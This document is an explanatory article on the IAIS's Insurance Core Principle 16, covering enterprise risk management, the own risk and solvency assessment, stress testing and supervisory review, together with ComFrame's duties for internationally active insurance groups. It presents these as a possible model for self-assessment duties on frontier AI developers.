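# IAIS Insurance Core Principle 16 and ComFrame as a Model for International AI Self-Assessment Duties

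## Insurance supervision and its international standards

Insurance Core Principle 16 (Principle 16), titled "Enterprise Risk Management for Solvency Purposes", is an international standard on how insurance companies manage and assess their own risks. Enterprise risk management (ERM) means managing all of a firm's risks together and linking them to its strategy and capital. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), whose members are the public authorities that oversee insurers, wrote Principle 16 as one of 24 Insurance Core Principles (ICPs), the minimum requirements for insurance supervision in every country. Several of the sixteen standards in Principle 16 concern the own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA), in which an insurer regularly assesses whether its risk management and its present and future solvency are adequate. A further set of standards, the Common Framework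 (ComFrame), adds duties for large insurance groups that operate across borders. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank examine how well individual countries observe the principles.

### Why insurers have a supervisor

An insurance customer, or policyholder, pays a premium now, and the insurer pays a claim later if, for example, the house burns down or the breadwinner dies. The gap may be a few months for car insurance, but it can be forty years for life insurance. Meanwhile, the insurer holds and invests the money, and the policyholder has no practical way to check that it will be there when a claim is due.

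Insurance works by pooling risk. A hypothetical insurer covers 10,000 houses, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down in a given year, and each fire costs it €200,000. On average, ten houses burn a year and claims total €2 million. At a yearly premium of €250 a house, the insurer collects €2.5 million, enough to pay for twelve fires. If the fires are independent, thirteen or more will happen in about one year in five, when premiums alone will not cover the claims. If the insurer also holds €1.5 million of its own money, it can pay for twenty fires, and more than twenty will happen in only about one year in 600.

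The extra €1.5 million is capital, the amount by which what an insurer owns exceeds what it owes. An insurer is solvent when it has enough to meet its obligations to policyholders, and capital keeps it solvent in a bad year. But one year in 600 holds only if the fires are independent. If half the houses stand in one dry valley, a single wildfire can burn hundreds of them. So the right amount of capital depends on how well the insurer understands its risks, including those that can cause losses at the same time. The IAIS's *Guidance paper on enterprise risk management for capital adequacy and solvency purposes* (2007) likewise says that it is natural for an insurer to manage risk and capital together, because risk management and capital both protect policyholders and investors from adverse events.

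An insurer's owners have a reason to hold less capital than policyholders would like, because they keep the profits of good years, while much of the loss in a very bad year falls on people with unpaid claims. For this reason, states give a public authority, the supervisor, power over insurers. The chapter headings of the IAIS's *Insurance Core Principles and Common Framework* (2019) outline the supervisor's work, which includes licensing insurers, checking that their directors and managers are suitable, reviewing their reports, ordering corrective measures, imposing sanctions and, if necessary, handling a failing insurer's exit from the market.

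The supervisor also enforces capital rules. The IAIS (2024) describes a prescribed capital requirement as a level of solvency below which supervisors will intervene. The level is set above zero so that supervisors can act to protect policyholders before the insurer's capital runs out.

### The IAIS and its legal status

Insurers sell across borders, but their supervisors are national. Since 1994, supervisors have agreed on common standards through the IAIS. *Year in Review 2025* (IAIS, 2026) describes it as a voluntary organisation of insurance supervisors from over 200 jurisdictions, which together account for 97% of the world's insurance premiums. The number of jurisdictions is larger than the number of sovereign states because any territory with its own insurance law counts as one. The Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, hosts the IAIS in Basel. All members sit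 in the General Meeting. An Executive Committee with 40 representatives from all regions sets the direction and appoints the Secretary General.

The members of the IAIS are agencies, not governments. In 2025 the Executive Committee included US representatives from the Federal Reserve, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, and the insurance departments of Connecticut and Idaho. New members that year included the securities commission of Pakistan and the financial superintendency of El Salvador. The association has no treaty basis, and no parliament has given it any power. It cannot make law or fine an insurer or a country.

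In its 2007 guidance paper, the IAIS wrote that the paper's concepts and terms should not be "interpreted as legally binding in a specific supervisory regime". Its language about expectations is firmer. When the General Meeting approved the latest revisions to the standards in December 2024, the IAIS announced that its members "are committed to implementing" them from 2025. No court enforces that commitment. The pressure to meet it comes from the members themselves, from outside assessment, and from the IAIS's membership in the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the large economies.

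### From standard to duty in two steps

The IAIS has no legal power, but its standards can still lead to legal duties if someone else imposes them. Standard 16.10, in the IAIS's *ICP and ComFrame Online Tool*, is addressed to the supervisor: "The supervisor requires the insurer to perform regularly its own risk and solvency assessment". Supervisors agree internationally on what each of them will require of insurers at home, and each country's law then makes the requirement binding on the company.

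In the ICPs, the IAIS uses "legislation" to cover acts of parliament, secondary legislation and legally enforceable rules set by the supervisor, and the principles rarely call for one form over another. "Supervisor" means every authority in a jurisdiction that does supervisory work, whether that is one agency or, as in the United States, dozens.

An insurer that skips an ORSA required by national law has broken that law, and its national supervisor can act against it. If the country has no such law, the insurer has breached no obligation, and the shortcoming is the country's. That shortcoming can show up when the IMF and the World Bank, or the IAIS itself, assess the country's supervision. The IAIS expects assessors to look at whether the supervisor applies the law in practice, as well as whether the law exists.

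Countries have considerable freedom in how they implement the ICPs. The principles apply to all markets, whatever their size or sophistication, but the IAIS states that there is "no mandated method of implementation". Under proportionality, a country may adapt the requirements to its legal system and market conditions, and a supervisor may be stricter with a risky insurer than with a safe one. This flexibility is probably a large part of why agencies from 200 jurisdictions could agree to one text. It also means that two countries can both claim to follow Standard 16.10 while requiring quite different things of their insurers, so anyone comparing them needs to look beyond the wording of the statute.

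### Principle statements, standards and guidance

The IAIS sorts the text of the ICPs into three levels that differ in force, and Principle 16 contains all three.

- A principle statement sets out an essential element of supervision that must be present in a jurisdiction. Under the statement of Principle 16, the supervisor requires each insurer to have an ERM framework that identifies, measures, reports and manages its risks in an ongoing and integrated way.
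- A standard is a high-level requirement that a jurisdiction should meet in order to demonstrate that it observes the principle. Standard 16.10, on the regular ORSA, is one.
- Guidance explains and illustrates. Guidance 16.10.1 recommends that the insurer document the main outcomes of its ORSA, together with the rationale, the calculations and any action plans.

Assessors grade a country on the standards but not on the guidance, which by the IAIS definition "does not represent any requirements". Guidance uses "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a suggestion. So a country has to make its insurers carry out an ORSA if it wants a good grade on Standard 16.10, but the advice to write down the reasoning and the calculations is not binding, even though an outsider checking an insurer's self-assessment would want those papers. Much of the detail in Principle 16 is guidance, and a reader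 who takes the whole text as a list of obligations will overestimate what countries have agreed to.

ComFrame follows the same pattern, with its own standards and guidance. The IAIS prints them in blue boxes inside the relevant principles, with numbers beginning "CF". They apply only to the supervision of the large cross-border groups.

### How the self-assessment became a standard

The ORSA began as advice in the guidance paper already mentioned, which the IAIS approved on 19 October 2007. The paper contained a chapter on the ORSA and eight "key features" of sound risk management that supervisors were to encourage in insurers. The IAIS called the paper an interim stage because supervisory practice was still emerging, and it expected the key features to form the basis of later standards.

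On 1 October 2011 the IAIS adopted the ICPs in their present series, including Principle 16. (The IAIS now gives 2011 as the year it first adopted the ICPs, although the 2007 paper cites an earlier set from 2003.) The IAIS's *ICP 16 Enterprise Risk Management for Solvency Purposes* (2011) repeats whole paragraphs of the 2007 paper, including the one on pooling and spreading risk. Some of the wording became stricter. The 2007 wording was that supervisors should "seek to ensure" that an insurer understood its risks, and the 2011 wording was that they should "seek to require" it. The new standards themselves opened with "The supervisor requires".

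Paragraph 16.0.9 of the 2011 text still acknowledged that some insurers and some markets might not fully achieve the principle in the near future. It also repeated, almost word for word from 2007, that nothing in it was "to be applied compulsorily by IAIS members". This disclaimer is compatible with the text's many requirements, because a country must meet them to be in line with the principle but decides for itself whether to try. The introductory paragraphs of Principle 16 no longer include the disclaimer. The legal position is unchanged, since membership is still voluntary, but the tone is more confident.

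The IAIS revises its principles slowly and in public stages. InsuranceNewsNet's *Key achievements mark week of International Association of Insurance Supervisors committee meetings* reported that the association's 2018 general meeting adopted one revised principle and endorsed others only as drafts. In November 2019 the IAIS thoroughly revised fourteen principles, including Principle 16, and adopted ComFrame. It hoped ComFrame would give supervisors "a common language" for dealing with large international insurance groups (Intelligent Insurer, 2019). Since then Principle 16 has had two layers of requirements, one for all insurers and another for the largest international ones.

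The current wording dates from 5 December 2024, when the general meeting in Cape Town adopted a narrower update along with a global capital standard for the cross-border groups. On climate risk, the IAIS made limited changes to guidance paragraphs, so the revised Principle 16 mentions climate in several places but adds no graded requirement on it. The IAIS also changed standards, which do count in an assessment, on liquidity (whether an insurer can get cash when it needs it), on an insurer's appetite for the risk that its business partners default, and on recovery planning.

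Principle 16 has not changed since. The IAIS says it last updated the ICPs in December 2024, and it describes 2025 as a shift from writing standards to getting countries to implement them. That year it also published a paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence in insurance, but such papers help supervisors apply existing standards and do not add new ones. From 21 November 2025 to 5 February 2026, the IAIS (2025) consulted on new ComFrame text that covers how the large groups report and disclose their capital figures, under ICP 9 and ICP 20, and adds one paragraph to the assessment methodology. The IAIS has since published the final version of the reporting and disclosure material, which does not change the ORSA.

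### The question for AI

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A self-assessment duty is a legal or agreed obligation on a firm to assess its own risks, record the result and answer for it to an outside body. Insurers in many countries have such a duty, based on an international text that does not itself bind them. Could states create a similar duty for frontier AI developers in the same two steps, first agreeing on a common standard for what national authorities must require and then passing national laws that bind the companies?

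## What Principle 16 requires an insurer to assess

Principle 16 has sixteen standards. The first nine concern the insurer's day-to-day risk management framework, and the next five concern the ORSA. Standard 16.15 covers recovery from severe stress, and Standard 16.16 covers the supervisor's review. In IAIS numbering, a two-part number such as 16.4 marks a graded standard, and a three-part number such as 16.4.1 marks guidance.

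The IAIS expects an insurer to assess how its business would fare in sufficiently bad conditions, then set its own risk limits and stay within them. The framework cannot aim to eliminate risk, because an insurer's business is taking on other people's risks.

### Identifying and measuring risks

Under Standard 16.1, the supervisor requires the insurer's framework to identify "all reasonably foreseeable and relevant material risks" and the ways in which they depend on one another. A material risk is one large enough to affect the insurer's finances or decisions. The guidance names six kinds for every insurer to consider, which the IAIS (2026) defines in its glossary roughly as follows:

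- Insurance risk: claims differ from what the insurer assumed when it set its prices and reserves.
- Market risk: the prices of its assets or liabilities move against it.
- Credit risk: someone who owes it money defaults or becomes less likely to pay.
- Concentration risk: too much of its exposure lies in one place, company or type of event.
- Operational risk: systems, procedures or staff fail, or an outside event disrupts them.
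- Liquidity risk: it cannot turn its assets into cash in time to pay what it owes.

An insurer may add other risks, such as legal, political and reputational risk. The duty covers only "reasonably foreseeable" risks, so an insurer does not breach the standard by missing a danger that nobody in its position could have foreseen. The guidance extends the duty slightly by recommending that insurers look for emerging risks and for changes in the risks they already know.

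Interdependence between risks changes how much capital an insurer needs to cover them. Suppose an insurer needs €100 million against storm claims alone and €100 million against investment losses alone. A common formula combines two amounts, A and B, as the square root of A² + B² + 2ρAB, where ρ is the correlation between the losses. It is 0 when the losses are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together in exact proportion. With ρ at 0, the insurer needs about €141 million for both risks together. At 0.5 it needs about €173 million, and at 1 it needs €200 million.

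Choosing the correlation ρ is the hard part, because catastrophe losses and market losses may show no strong link in ordinary years but a much closer one in a crisis, for instance if an earthquake damages a country's economy as well as its buildings. An insurer that estimates ρ from ordinary years will then hold too little capital for a crisis. Guidance 16.1.4 therefore recommends looking at how risks move together in extreme conditions.

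Under Standard 16.2, the supervisor requires the framework to provide for quantifying risks and their interdependencies with "a sufficiently wide range of techniques". The level of a risk combines its probability with its impact, and the best way to estimate them depends on the data available. A motor insurer has data on thousands of collisions a year and can use ordinary statistics. An insurer of buildings in an earthquake zone may have only a few relevant earthquakes on record, so it has to rely more on modelling and judgement.

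The principle refers repeatedly to stress tests and scenario analysis. In a stress test, the insurer changes one or more factors that could severely affect it, such as interest rates, and calculates the financial damage. In a scenario analysis, it examines the effect of a combination of circumstances, such as a recession with falling share prices and a rise in cancelled policies. It can choose a few scenarios by hand or have a computer simulate many thousands and study the spread of results. Standard 16.2 also includes stress tests of the insurer's whole balance sheet against macroeconomic shocks, but only "as necessary", so the supervisor decides which insurers have to run them.

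Many large insurers calculate their risks with an internal model, which they have built or adapted for their own use. The IAIS encourages such models where they suit the business, but warns that no model can exactly replicate the real world. Its guidance recommends that people other than the model's creators validate it, and that the insurer consider outside specialists if its own staff cannot be independent enough. If an insurer wants to use its model to calculate its regulatory capital requirement, the capital it must hold under the rules, Principle 17 on capital adequacy requires the supervisor to approve the model first.

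### Risk appetite and limits

Once an insurer knows its risks, it has to decide how much risk to accept. Under Standard 16.4, the supervisor requires every insurer to have a risk appetite statement. The IAIS defines risk appetite as the aggregate level and types of risk an insurer is willing to assume to reach its objectives. The appetite has to stay within the insurer's risk capacity, which is the most risk it could bear with its present resources, given its capital, cash needs, staff and systems, and obligations to policyholders and others.

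The standard also covers translating the risk appetite into detailed limits for daily business, because a general statement about willingness to take risk does little to guide an employee deciding whether to insure one more house. For example, an insurer's board might decide that its capital should never fall below 130% of the regulatory requirement. If managers calculate that a wildfire in a certain valley could push capital below that level, they might cap the total insured value there at €50 million. Once the total reaches the cap, the sales office would have to turn down the next applicant or get approval from above.

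Standard 16.3 requires the framework to reflect how the insurer's risk appetite, limits, capital and risk monitoring relate to one another. If the insurer in the example wants to double its business in the valley, it would need a higher limit and probably more capital.

Each insurer chooses its own risk appetite. The standards in Principle 16 set no maximum level of risk, so a cautious insurer and an adventurous one can both satisfy 16.4 if each has a risk appetite statement that covers its material risks and has turned that statement into limits. Capital rules and the supervisor's judgement limit how much risk an insurer can take. Guidance 16.16.7 suggests that supervisors discuss the statement with the board and compare it with strategy papers and board reports to see whether the appetite influenced the insurer's decisions.

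### Investments, underwriting and cash

Standards 16.5 to 16.9 cover the parts of the business where an insurer takes most of its risks. They mainly concern written policies, whose content the insurer has some freedom to decide.

Insurers collect premiums well before they pay claims, so they must invest the money in a way that keeps it available when claims fall due. Standard 16.5 therefore covers asset-liability management, the coordination of what an insurer owns with what it owes.

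The difficulty is greatest for long promises. Suppose a life insurer must pay €100 million in thirty years, but the longest bonds available run for fifteen. At an interest rate of 4%, it needs to invest about €31 million today. After fifteen years, that investment has grown to about €56 million, and the insurer has to buy new bonds. If rates have fallen to 2%, it will end up with only about €75 million, a quarter less than it owes. The IAIS recommends that the policy address this mismatch, for example by having the insurer hold enough capital against it. It does not expect insurers to match every payment with an asset of the same length, which may be impossible.

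Standard 16.6 requires an insurer's investment policy to reflect its risk appetite and contain explicit procedures for complex or opaque assets. If the supervisor considers it necessary, the policy must also specify how much default risk the insurer will accept from its counterparties (the banks, reinsurers and other firms that owe it money).

Underwriting is the decision whether to insure an applicant and on what terms. It needs care because the people who most want insurance are often those most likely to claim. Toronto Centre's *Enterprise Risk Management for Insurers* (2015), a training note for supervisors, gives the example of life insurance, which people in poor health are more likely to buy. Under Standard 16.7, the underwriting policy must cover the kinds of risk the insurer takes on, any material link between them and the wider economy, and how underwriting fits with pricing and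 reinsurance. In reinsurance, another company takes over part of the insurer's risk for a premium. This creates a new risk, because the reinsurer may fail to pay. The guidance recommends checking that the original risk will not come back to the insurer in bad conditions.

An insurer can have more than enough assets and still be unable to pay on time if its money is in office buildings and long-term loans and many customers cash in their savings policies in the same month. Standard 16.8 requires every insurer's framework to contain strategies and processes for having enough cash in normal and stressed conditions. If the supervisor considers more necessary for an insurer, Standard 16.9 adds four items: liquidity stress tests, a stock of assets the insurer can sell quickly, a plan for raising emergency funds, and a report to the supervisor on how the insurer manages liquidity risk.

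### The ORSA and the people responsible for it

In the ORSA, the insurer judges whether this daily management is good enough. Standard 16.10 covers risk management as well as solvency, so an insurer with plenty of capital can still get a poor result because of poor controls.

The table sets what the five ORSA standards require beside what the guidance only recommends.

| Subject | Standard | Guidance |
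|---|---|---|
| Timing | Perform the ORSA regularly (16.10) | Perform a new one after a significant change in risk profile (16.12.1) |
| Responsibility | Board and senior management (16.11) | Independent review of its effectiveness, where appropriate (16.11.2) |
| Scope | All reasonably foreseeable and relevant material risks, including six named kinds (16.12) | State which risks are quantifiable and which are not (16.12.2) |
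| Financial resources | Determine the overall resources needed (16.13) | Explain differences between economic and regulatory capital (16.13.2) |
| The future | Look further ahead than the capital rules typically do (16.14) | Use a horizon of, for example, 3 to 5 years (16.14.6); apply reverse stress tests (16.14.3) |

Principle 16 does not define "regularly." In a questionnaire for a peer review of the principle, the IAIS asked supervisors how their countries interpret the word, for example as annually or less often, and whether insurers have a submission deadline. If an insurer that assesses itself annually finishes its ORSA in January and buys a large competitor in March, the January assessment does not cover the combined company. The IAIS recommends a new ORSA in such a case, but the standard does not require one before the following January. The 2007 IAIS paper listed responsiveness to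 change among its eight key features, but none of the sixteen present standards is devoted to it.

The ORSA is the insurer's own assessment. Under Guidance 16.10.2, it should largely follow from how the insurer is structured and how it manages itself, so there is no international template. An insurer that sells only funeral policies in one country can write a very different assessment from one that insures ships and satellites. This makes each assessment more useful to the insurer that wrote it but harder for an outsider to compare with others.

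Standard 16.11 makes the board and senior management responsible for the ORSA. The board is ultimately responsible for overseeing the insurer, and senior management runs it from day to day. Under the guidance, the board should therefore adopt a rigorous process for setting and approving the ORSA, and should oversee senior management as it carries out that process. If the ORSA omits a risk that later causes a loss, the directors cannot treat the omission as a matter for the risk department alone.

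The arrangement has a weakness, since those who answer for the assessment are also those whose decisions it covers. A chief executive who has promised shareholders rapid growth has little reason to welcome a finding that the growth is unsafe, and staff may know this. In 2007 the IAIS wanted a culture of realistic reporting, as opposed to reporting that is "excessively optimistic, slow or inappropriately filtered". Independent validation could help, but it is only guidance and applies "where appropriate". The reviewer may also be an employee, provided that the review is independent and the person has suitable experience. For most insurers, then, the only outside check that the standards guarantee is the supervisor's own review under 16.16. (The large cross-border groups also have to obtain an independent review of their risk framework.)

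Standard 16.12 sets the scope of the own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA). The ORSA must cover the six kinds of risk listed in the guidance to Standard 16.1, plus group risk if the insurer belongs to a group. Because Standard 16.12 lists these risks in the standard itself, a country that lets insurers leave operational risk out of the ORSA falls short of a requirement on which it is graded. The ORSA must also identify how risk management relates to the amount and quality of the insurer's financial resources.

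Where necessary, the insurer must also use the ORSA to test its resilience against "severe but plausible" macroeconomic stresses and the effect of stress on its large counterparties. The second test matters because a counterparty may fail when the insurer most needs it. For example, a very destructive hurricane leaves an insurer with its largest claims against its reinsurers and also weakens those reinsurers. If the insurer tests the storm and a reinsurer's default separately, it may not notice that it could survive either one but not both together.

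### Risks without reliable numbers

Some of an insurer's risks, such as the collapse of its reputation or the failure of a new strategy, have no usable statistics. For the capital requirement, Principle 17's guidance allows countries to use simple proxies for risks that are hard to quantify, and adds that controls or exposure limits may be more appropriate than extra capital. For example, an insurer worried about fraud by its claims staff will usually gain more from having a second person approve large payments than from setting aside another €5 million.

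The same guidance states that an insurer should address all its material risks in the ORSA, even those it cannot quantify. The ORSA therefore covers risks that the capital formula does not. For a risk that is not readily quantifiable, Guidance 16.2.16 recommends a qualitative assessment that is detailed enough to be useful. The insurer should analyse its controls on the risk and consider events that could lead to an operational failure or high costs. For example, it might describe what would stop working if its main computer system failed, how long staff could manage by hand, when the company last tested its backup and who would decide to switch to it.

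Guidance 16.12.2 adds that the ORSA should explicitly state which risks are quantifiable and which are not. This guards against a common misreading. Without that statement, a director may assume that a total of €380 million for "all risks" includes reputational and strategic risks when it does not.

A reverse stress test is also suited to this problem. In an ordinary stress test, the insurer starts from an event and calculates the loss, so it can only test events that someone has already thought of and considered worth testing. In a reverse stress test, the insurer assumes it has failed and works back to the events that would cause the failure. It does not need a probability to begin. The cause may be a financial shock, the loss of a licence, or a scandal after which nobody will buy its policies. The IAIS notes that the exercise may be largely qualitative, because its purpose is to find suitable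 actions rather than to measure the insurer's financial condition.

All three recommendations are guidance for ordinary insurers, although reverse stress testing is a standard for the large cross-border groups. The graded duty is more general. Standard 16.12 covers all reasonably foreseeable material risks, and Standard 16.14 requires an insurer to combine quantitative and qualitative elements when it analyses its future. An insurer therefore may not leave out a risk just because it cannot measure it, but how thoroughly it must deal with that risk depends on its national supervisor.

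### Regulatory and economic capital

Standard 16.13 requires the insurer to determine the overall financial resources it needs, given its risk appetite and business plans. This introduces a second capital figure, economic capital, alongside the regulatory capital requirement. The IAIS defines economic capital as the capital an insurer needs to satisfy its risk appetite and support its plans, based on an economic assessment of its own risks.

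The two figures can differ in either direction. Supervisors have to design a standard formula for a whole market, so it may fit an unusual insurer badly. If a company insures factories along a single river, its own calculation may well exceed a requirement that assumes an average spread of risks. A company whose risks are better spread than the formula assumes may arrive at a lower figure. An insurer may also want more capital than the law requires so that it can grow or earn a good credit rating.

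An insurer must meet the regulatory capital requirement even if it believes that it needs less capital. Principle 16 is less clear about an insurer that believes it needs more. The insurer must base its risk management on "consideration of" its economic capital and must assess whether its capital is adequate for "any additional capital needs". Neither phrase requires it to hold the higher amount, so the ORSA is not a second capital requirement. However, the ORSA does produce a record that the insurer knew of the difference between the regulatory requirement and its own estimate, and the guidance recommends that the insurer be able to analyse and explain that difference.

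The standard covers the quality of capital as well as the amount. Money from ordinary shareholders absorbs losses while the insurer is still in business. Many systems also count some kinds of long-term debt as capital, but this debt protects policyholders mainly after the insurer has failed, because lenders are then repaid only after policyholders. Guidance 16.13.4 warns insurers not to assume that they can raise new capital when they need it. In stressed markets, probably only insurers that already have plenty of high-quality capital can raise more on reasonable terms, so an insurer that plans to issue new shares in a crisis may find no buyers.

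### Continuity analysis

The capital requirement typically covers shocks over a short period, such as the one year the IAIS uses as an example. It includes the effects of those shocks over the full life of the policies, so if interest rates drop this year, the insurer has to count the effect on pension payments decades from now. But the calculation does not cover a second drop in year three, or losses on a product the insurer plans to launch next spring.

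Standard 16.14 requires the insurer to analyse its ability to continue in business, and the risk management and financial resources it would need, over a longer period than capital rules typically use. The analysis must include projections of its future financial position and its ability to meet future capital requirements. The guidance gives three to five years as an example of a suitable period, as the IAIS did in 2007. It also recommends that insurers pay particular attention to new business plans and to product design and pricing, and that the projections be approved at a sufficiently senior level.

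A three-year plan may be too short for some insurers. Toronto Centre describes a cycle in non-life insurance in which good profits attract competitors, prices fall until the industry loses money, some insurers leave, and prices rise again. A full cycle averages five to seven years. An insurer that plans three years ahead near the top of the cycle and assumes present prices will last may have no bad years in its central forecast.

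### A worked example

A hypothetical insurer has capital of €500 million against a regulatory requirement of €300 million, a ratio of 167%. Over the next three years, it plans to earn €90 million and pay out €50 million in dividends, which would bring its capital to €540 million. It also plans to sell many more policies, which would raise the requirement to €380 million. For its ORSA, it tests the plan against a severe loss of €180 million at the end of the third year.

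| Situation | Capital (€ million) | Requirement (€ million) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 500 | 300 | 167% |
| End of the three-year plan | 540 | 380 | 142% |
| End of plan, after a loss of 180 | 360 | 380 | 95% |
| The same loss, with all dividends cancelled | 410 | 380 | 108% |
| Reverse stress test: a loss of 160 | 380 | 380 | 100% |

Today's ratio of 167% is correct, but it doesn't account for the insurer's planned growth. If the loss of €180 million occurred today, the insurer would still have €320 million of capital against a requirement of €300 million, or 107%. The same loss in three years would put it in breach, even though it would have more capital by then, because the growth plan adds €80 million to the requirement and only €40 million to the capital.

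With a ratio of 95%, the insurer would still own €360 million more than it owes. But it would have fallen below the level at which, under Principle 17, the supervisor requires it to raise capital or reduce its risks. The supervisor might limit its dividends, restrict the business it can write or demand a plan for restoring its capital. Well below that level is a second threshold, the minimum capital requirement, where the supervisor takes its strongest measures and may withdraw the licence.

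Cancelling the dividends brings the ratio back to 108%, but only if the insurer has not already paid them. If it pays the €50 million in three equal yearly instalments and the loss strikes after the second, it can cancel only the last one, which leaves it with about €377 million, or 99%, still in breach. The 108% projected for the end of year three therefore depends on the board acting earlier. The IAIS recommends that insurers identify measures they could "realistically take" and consider whether to take some of them in advance. This insurer could make its later dividends depend on results, buy more reinsurance or grow more slowly. If slower growth meant that the requirement rose to €360 million instead of €380 million, the stress would leave the insurer at exactly 100%, before counting any profit it gave up by selling less.

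The reverse stress test starts with an outcome and works back to its causes. In this case, the insurer could lose €160 million before its ratio falls to 100%. (The recommendation in Guidance 16.14.3 concerns events that would cause the business to fail, but the wider description in 16.2.21 includes a fall below "a predefined level", such as 100%.) Managers then have to work out what could cause a loss that large. If one bad storm season could do it, they should probably change the plan. If it would take a record storm, a market crash and the default of the main reinsurer in the same year, they may decide to accept the risk. The loss need not come from a catastrophe. If the insurer earns none of its planned €90 million, a further loss of €70 million is enough.

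The insurer may also have set itself a stricter limit. With a risk appetite of at least 130% of the requirement, as in the earlier example, it needs €494 million at the end of the plan. It could then lose only €46 million before falling below that limit, compared with €110 million today.

An insurer can make an ordinary stress test easier to pass by choosing a smaller shock. If the insurer had chosen a loss of €120 million, it would have ended at 111% and could have reported that its plan withstands a severe shock. The reverse stress test is harder to weaken in this way because it does not depend on the size of the shock the insurer picks. It still depends on the insurer's honesty about which events could cause the loss, and both tests depend on the insurer's forecasts of profit and growth.

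### Recovery from severe stress

Under Standard 16.15, the supervisor requires insurers to evaluate in advance their specific risks and their options for recovering from severe stress. The insurer in the example would have started this evaluation in its ORSA, and the guidance allows insurers to base it on parts of the ORSA.

Some insurers must also prepare a recovery plan, which identifies how they could restore their finances. The supervisor must have a process, with established criteria, for deciding which insurers need one. At a minimum, this includes any insurer that the supervisor considers systemically important or critical if it fails. The supervisor must also ensure that each insurer that needs a plan has one and reviews it regularly.

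This standard is considerably stricter than its predecessor. Under the earlier wording, which the IAIS printed in its peer review questionnaire, supervisors required insurers to evaluate their risks and options in possible recovery scenarios only "as necessary", and the standard did not mention a recovery plan. Now insurers generally must do the evaluation, although a small insurer's can be much simpler than a large one's, and some insurers must also have a plan.

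Under the guidance, the supervisor should require an insurer in severe stress to act whether or not it has a recovery plan, and the actions may differ from those in the plan. Much of a plan's benefit probably comes from preparing it, because an insurer that has already worked out which business it could sell, how long a sale would take and whose consent it needs can start the sale on the first day of a crisis.

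### The supervisor's review

The requirements described so far depend on the insurer's own judgement. Under Standard 16.16, the supervisor reviews the insurer's framework, including the ORSA, and "where necessary" requires the insurer to strengthen its framework, solvency assessment or capital management.

The supervisor's role has grown since the first version of the ORSA. In 2007 the IAIS described the assessment as primarily for the insurer's own board and senior management, with output that "may also serve" the supervisor. Guidance 16.16.1 now states that the output "should serve as an important tool" in the supervisor's review. No standard in Principle 16 expressly requires insurers to submit an ORSA report, but the IAIS recommends in guidance that supervisors receive one regularly, and a supervisor could hardly carry out the review in 16.16 without seeing the ORSA in some form. Standard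 16.9 does expressly require a liquidity report from the insurers it applies to.

According to the guidance, the supervisor should ask whether the insurer is within its stated risk appetite, who is responsible for what, and what modelling and stress testing it does. The supervisor should have access to the important test results and the assumptions behind them, and should be able to order additional calculations. It may also prescribe a standard test for a group of insurers or the whole market. These last two powers partly address the problem of an insurer choosing a conveniently mild stress. If the insurer in the example had tested a loss of €120 million, the supervisor could tell it to repeat the test with €180 million, or could require all its competitors to test against the same storm and then compare the results.

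If the supervisor finds an insurer's risk management or solvency assessment inadequate, it should take appropriate measures, such as demanding more reports or setting additional requirements. Under the guidance to Principle 17, the supervisor may also take preventive measures while an insurer's capital is still sufficient if it expects the capital to fall below the requirement in the near term. A projection in the ORSA can justify these measures.

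The IAIS is more cautious about supervisors requiring more capital in response to a poor ORSA. Guidance 16.16.14 allows additional quantitative requirements only in appropriate circumstances and under a transparent framework. If supervisors routinely added such requirements, insurers with similar risks could face different rules, and the common formula would lose much of its value. Another reason for restraint may be that insurers have an incentive to admit fewer weaknesses if they expect each one to raise their capital requirement.

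The review also requires considerable expertise from the supervisor. Supervisory staff must understand an internal model's assumptions before they can challenge the model, and they need their own view of what could happen so that they can judge whether a stress is severe enough. The IAIS recommends that supervisors have "sufficient and appropriate resources and capabilities" for the review.

No standard in Principle 16 requires an insurer to publish its ORSA, so policyholders may never see it. Guidance 16.16.13 says that publishing information on risk management can improve transparency, but advises supervisors to consider disclosure rules carefully because the information is proprietary.

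## Additional duties for internationally active insurance groups

Principle 16 applies to insurance groups as well as to single companies, so a group already needs a risk management framework and an ORSA of its own. But a group with companies in many countries has many supervisors, each responsible mainly for those in its own territory. The IAIS adopted ComFrame in 2019 so that one supervisor would oversee the whole group.

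A hypothetical group owns three insurers in three countries: a home company, a northern company and a coastal company. The northern company has lent €100 million to the coastal company, and the home company has guaranteed the loan. The northern supervisor finds a loan with a good guarantee, the coastal supervisor finds a company with plenty of cash, and the home supervisor finds a guarantee that has never cost anything. If a hurricane ruins the coastal company and the northern company calls on the guarantee, the home company has to repay the loan, even though it has never sold a policy in the coastal company's country.

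The group's combined accounts may not show the danger either, because accountants remove loans between members when they combine the accounts. The IAIS warns in its guidance that the risks of such transactions may not be evident on a consolidated basis.

Under ComFrame, a single group-wide supervisor is responsible for supervising an internationally active insurance group (IAIG) as a whole. The other supervisors remain responsible for the insurers in their own countries and consider how their actions affect the rest of the group. Some group-wide supervisors have legal power over the parent company and its other subsidiaries, including non-insurers, while others have to work through the insurers they supervise. The IAIS mostly accepts either arrangement if the outcome is the same. Under Standard 23.3, a supervisor may not exclude a company from the scope of group-wide supervision merely because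 it lacks legal power over that company.

ComFrame's second aim is to make the supervision of these groups comparable between countries. IAIS's *2013 Draft ComFrame* (2013) already included this aim, as ComFrame was to "foster commonality" where national rules limited comparability.

### Which groups qualify

Under Standard CF 23.0.a, an IAIG has to meet two criteria.

- International activity: the group writes premiums in three or more jurisdictions, and at least 10% of its gross written premiums come from outside its home jurisdiction.
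- Size: averaged over the latest three years, the group has either $50 billion or more in assets or $10 billion or more in gross written premiums.

Gross written premiums are what customers pay for their policies, before the insurer pays any of it to reinsurers. A group with premiums of $12 billion, including $1.5 billion from two foreign countries, qualifies. A group with premiums of $8 billion and assets of $45 billion is too small to qualify, even if it does most of its business abroad. A purely domestic insurer with assets of $500 billion does not qualify either, because ComFrame is for groups that are both large and international.

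For the first criterion, the United States counts as one jurisdiction, while each member state of the European Union counts separately. An insurer that sells policies in all fifty US states and nowhere else is therefore not internationally active, but one that sells in Belgium, France and the Netherlands may be.

The IAIS has not changed the figures since the 2013 draft. They are in dollars and do not rise with inflation, so a group can reach them today with less real business than it would have needed then. (An agreement on frontier AI developers would need a threshold too, and would face the same problem if it fixed a number in advance.)

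The group-wide supervisor decides whether a group qualifies, in cooperation with the other supervisors involved. Any of those supervisors can start the process. The group-wide supervisor must tell the group what it has decided and why. It must also review its decisions regularly, at least once every three years according to the guidance.

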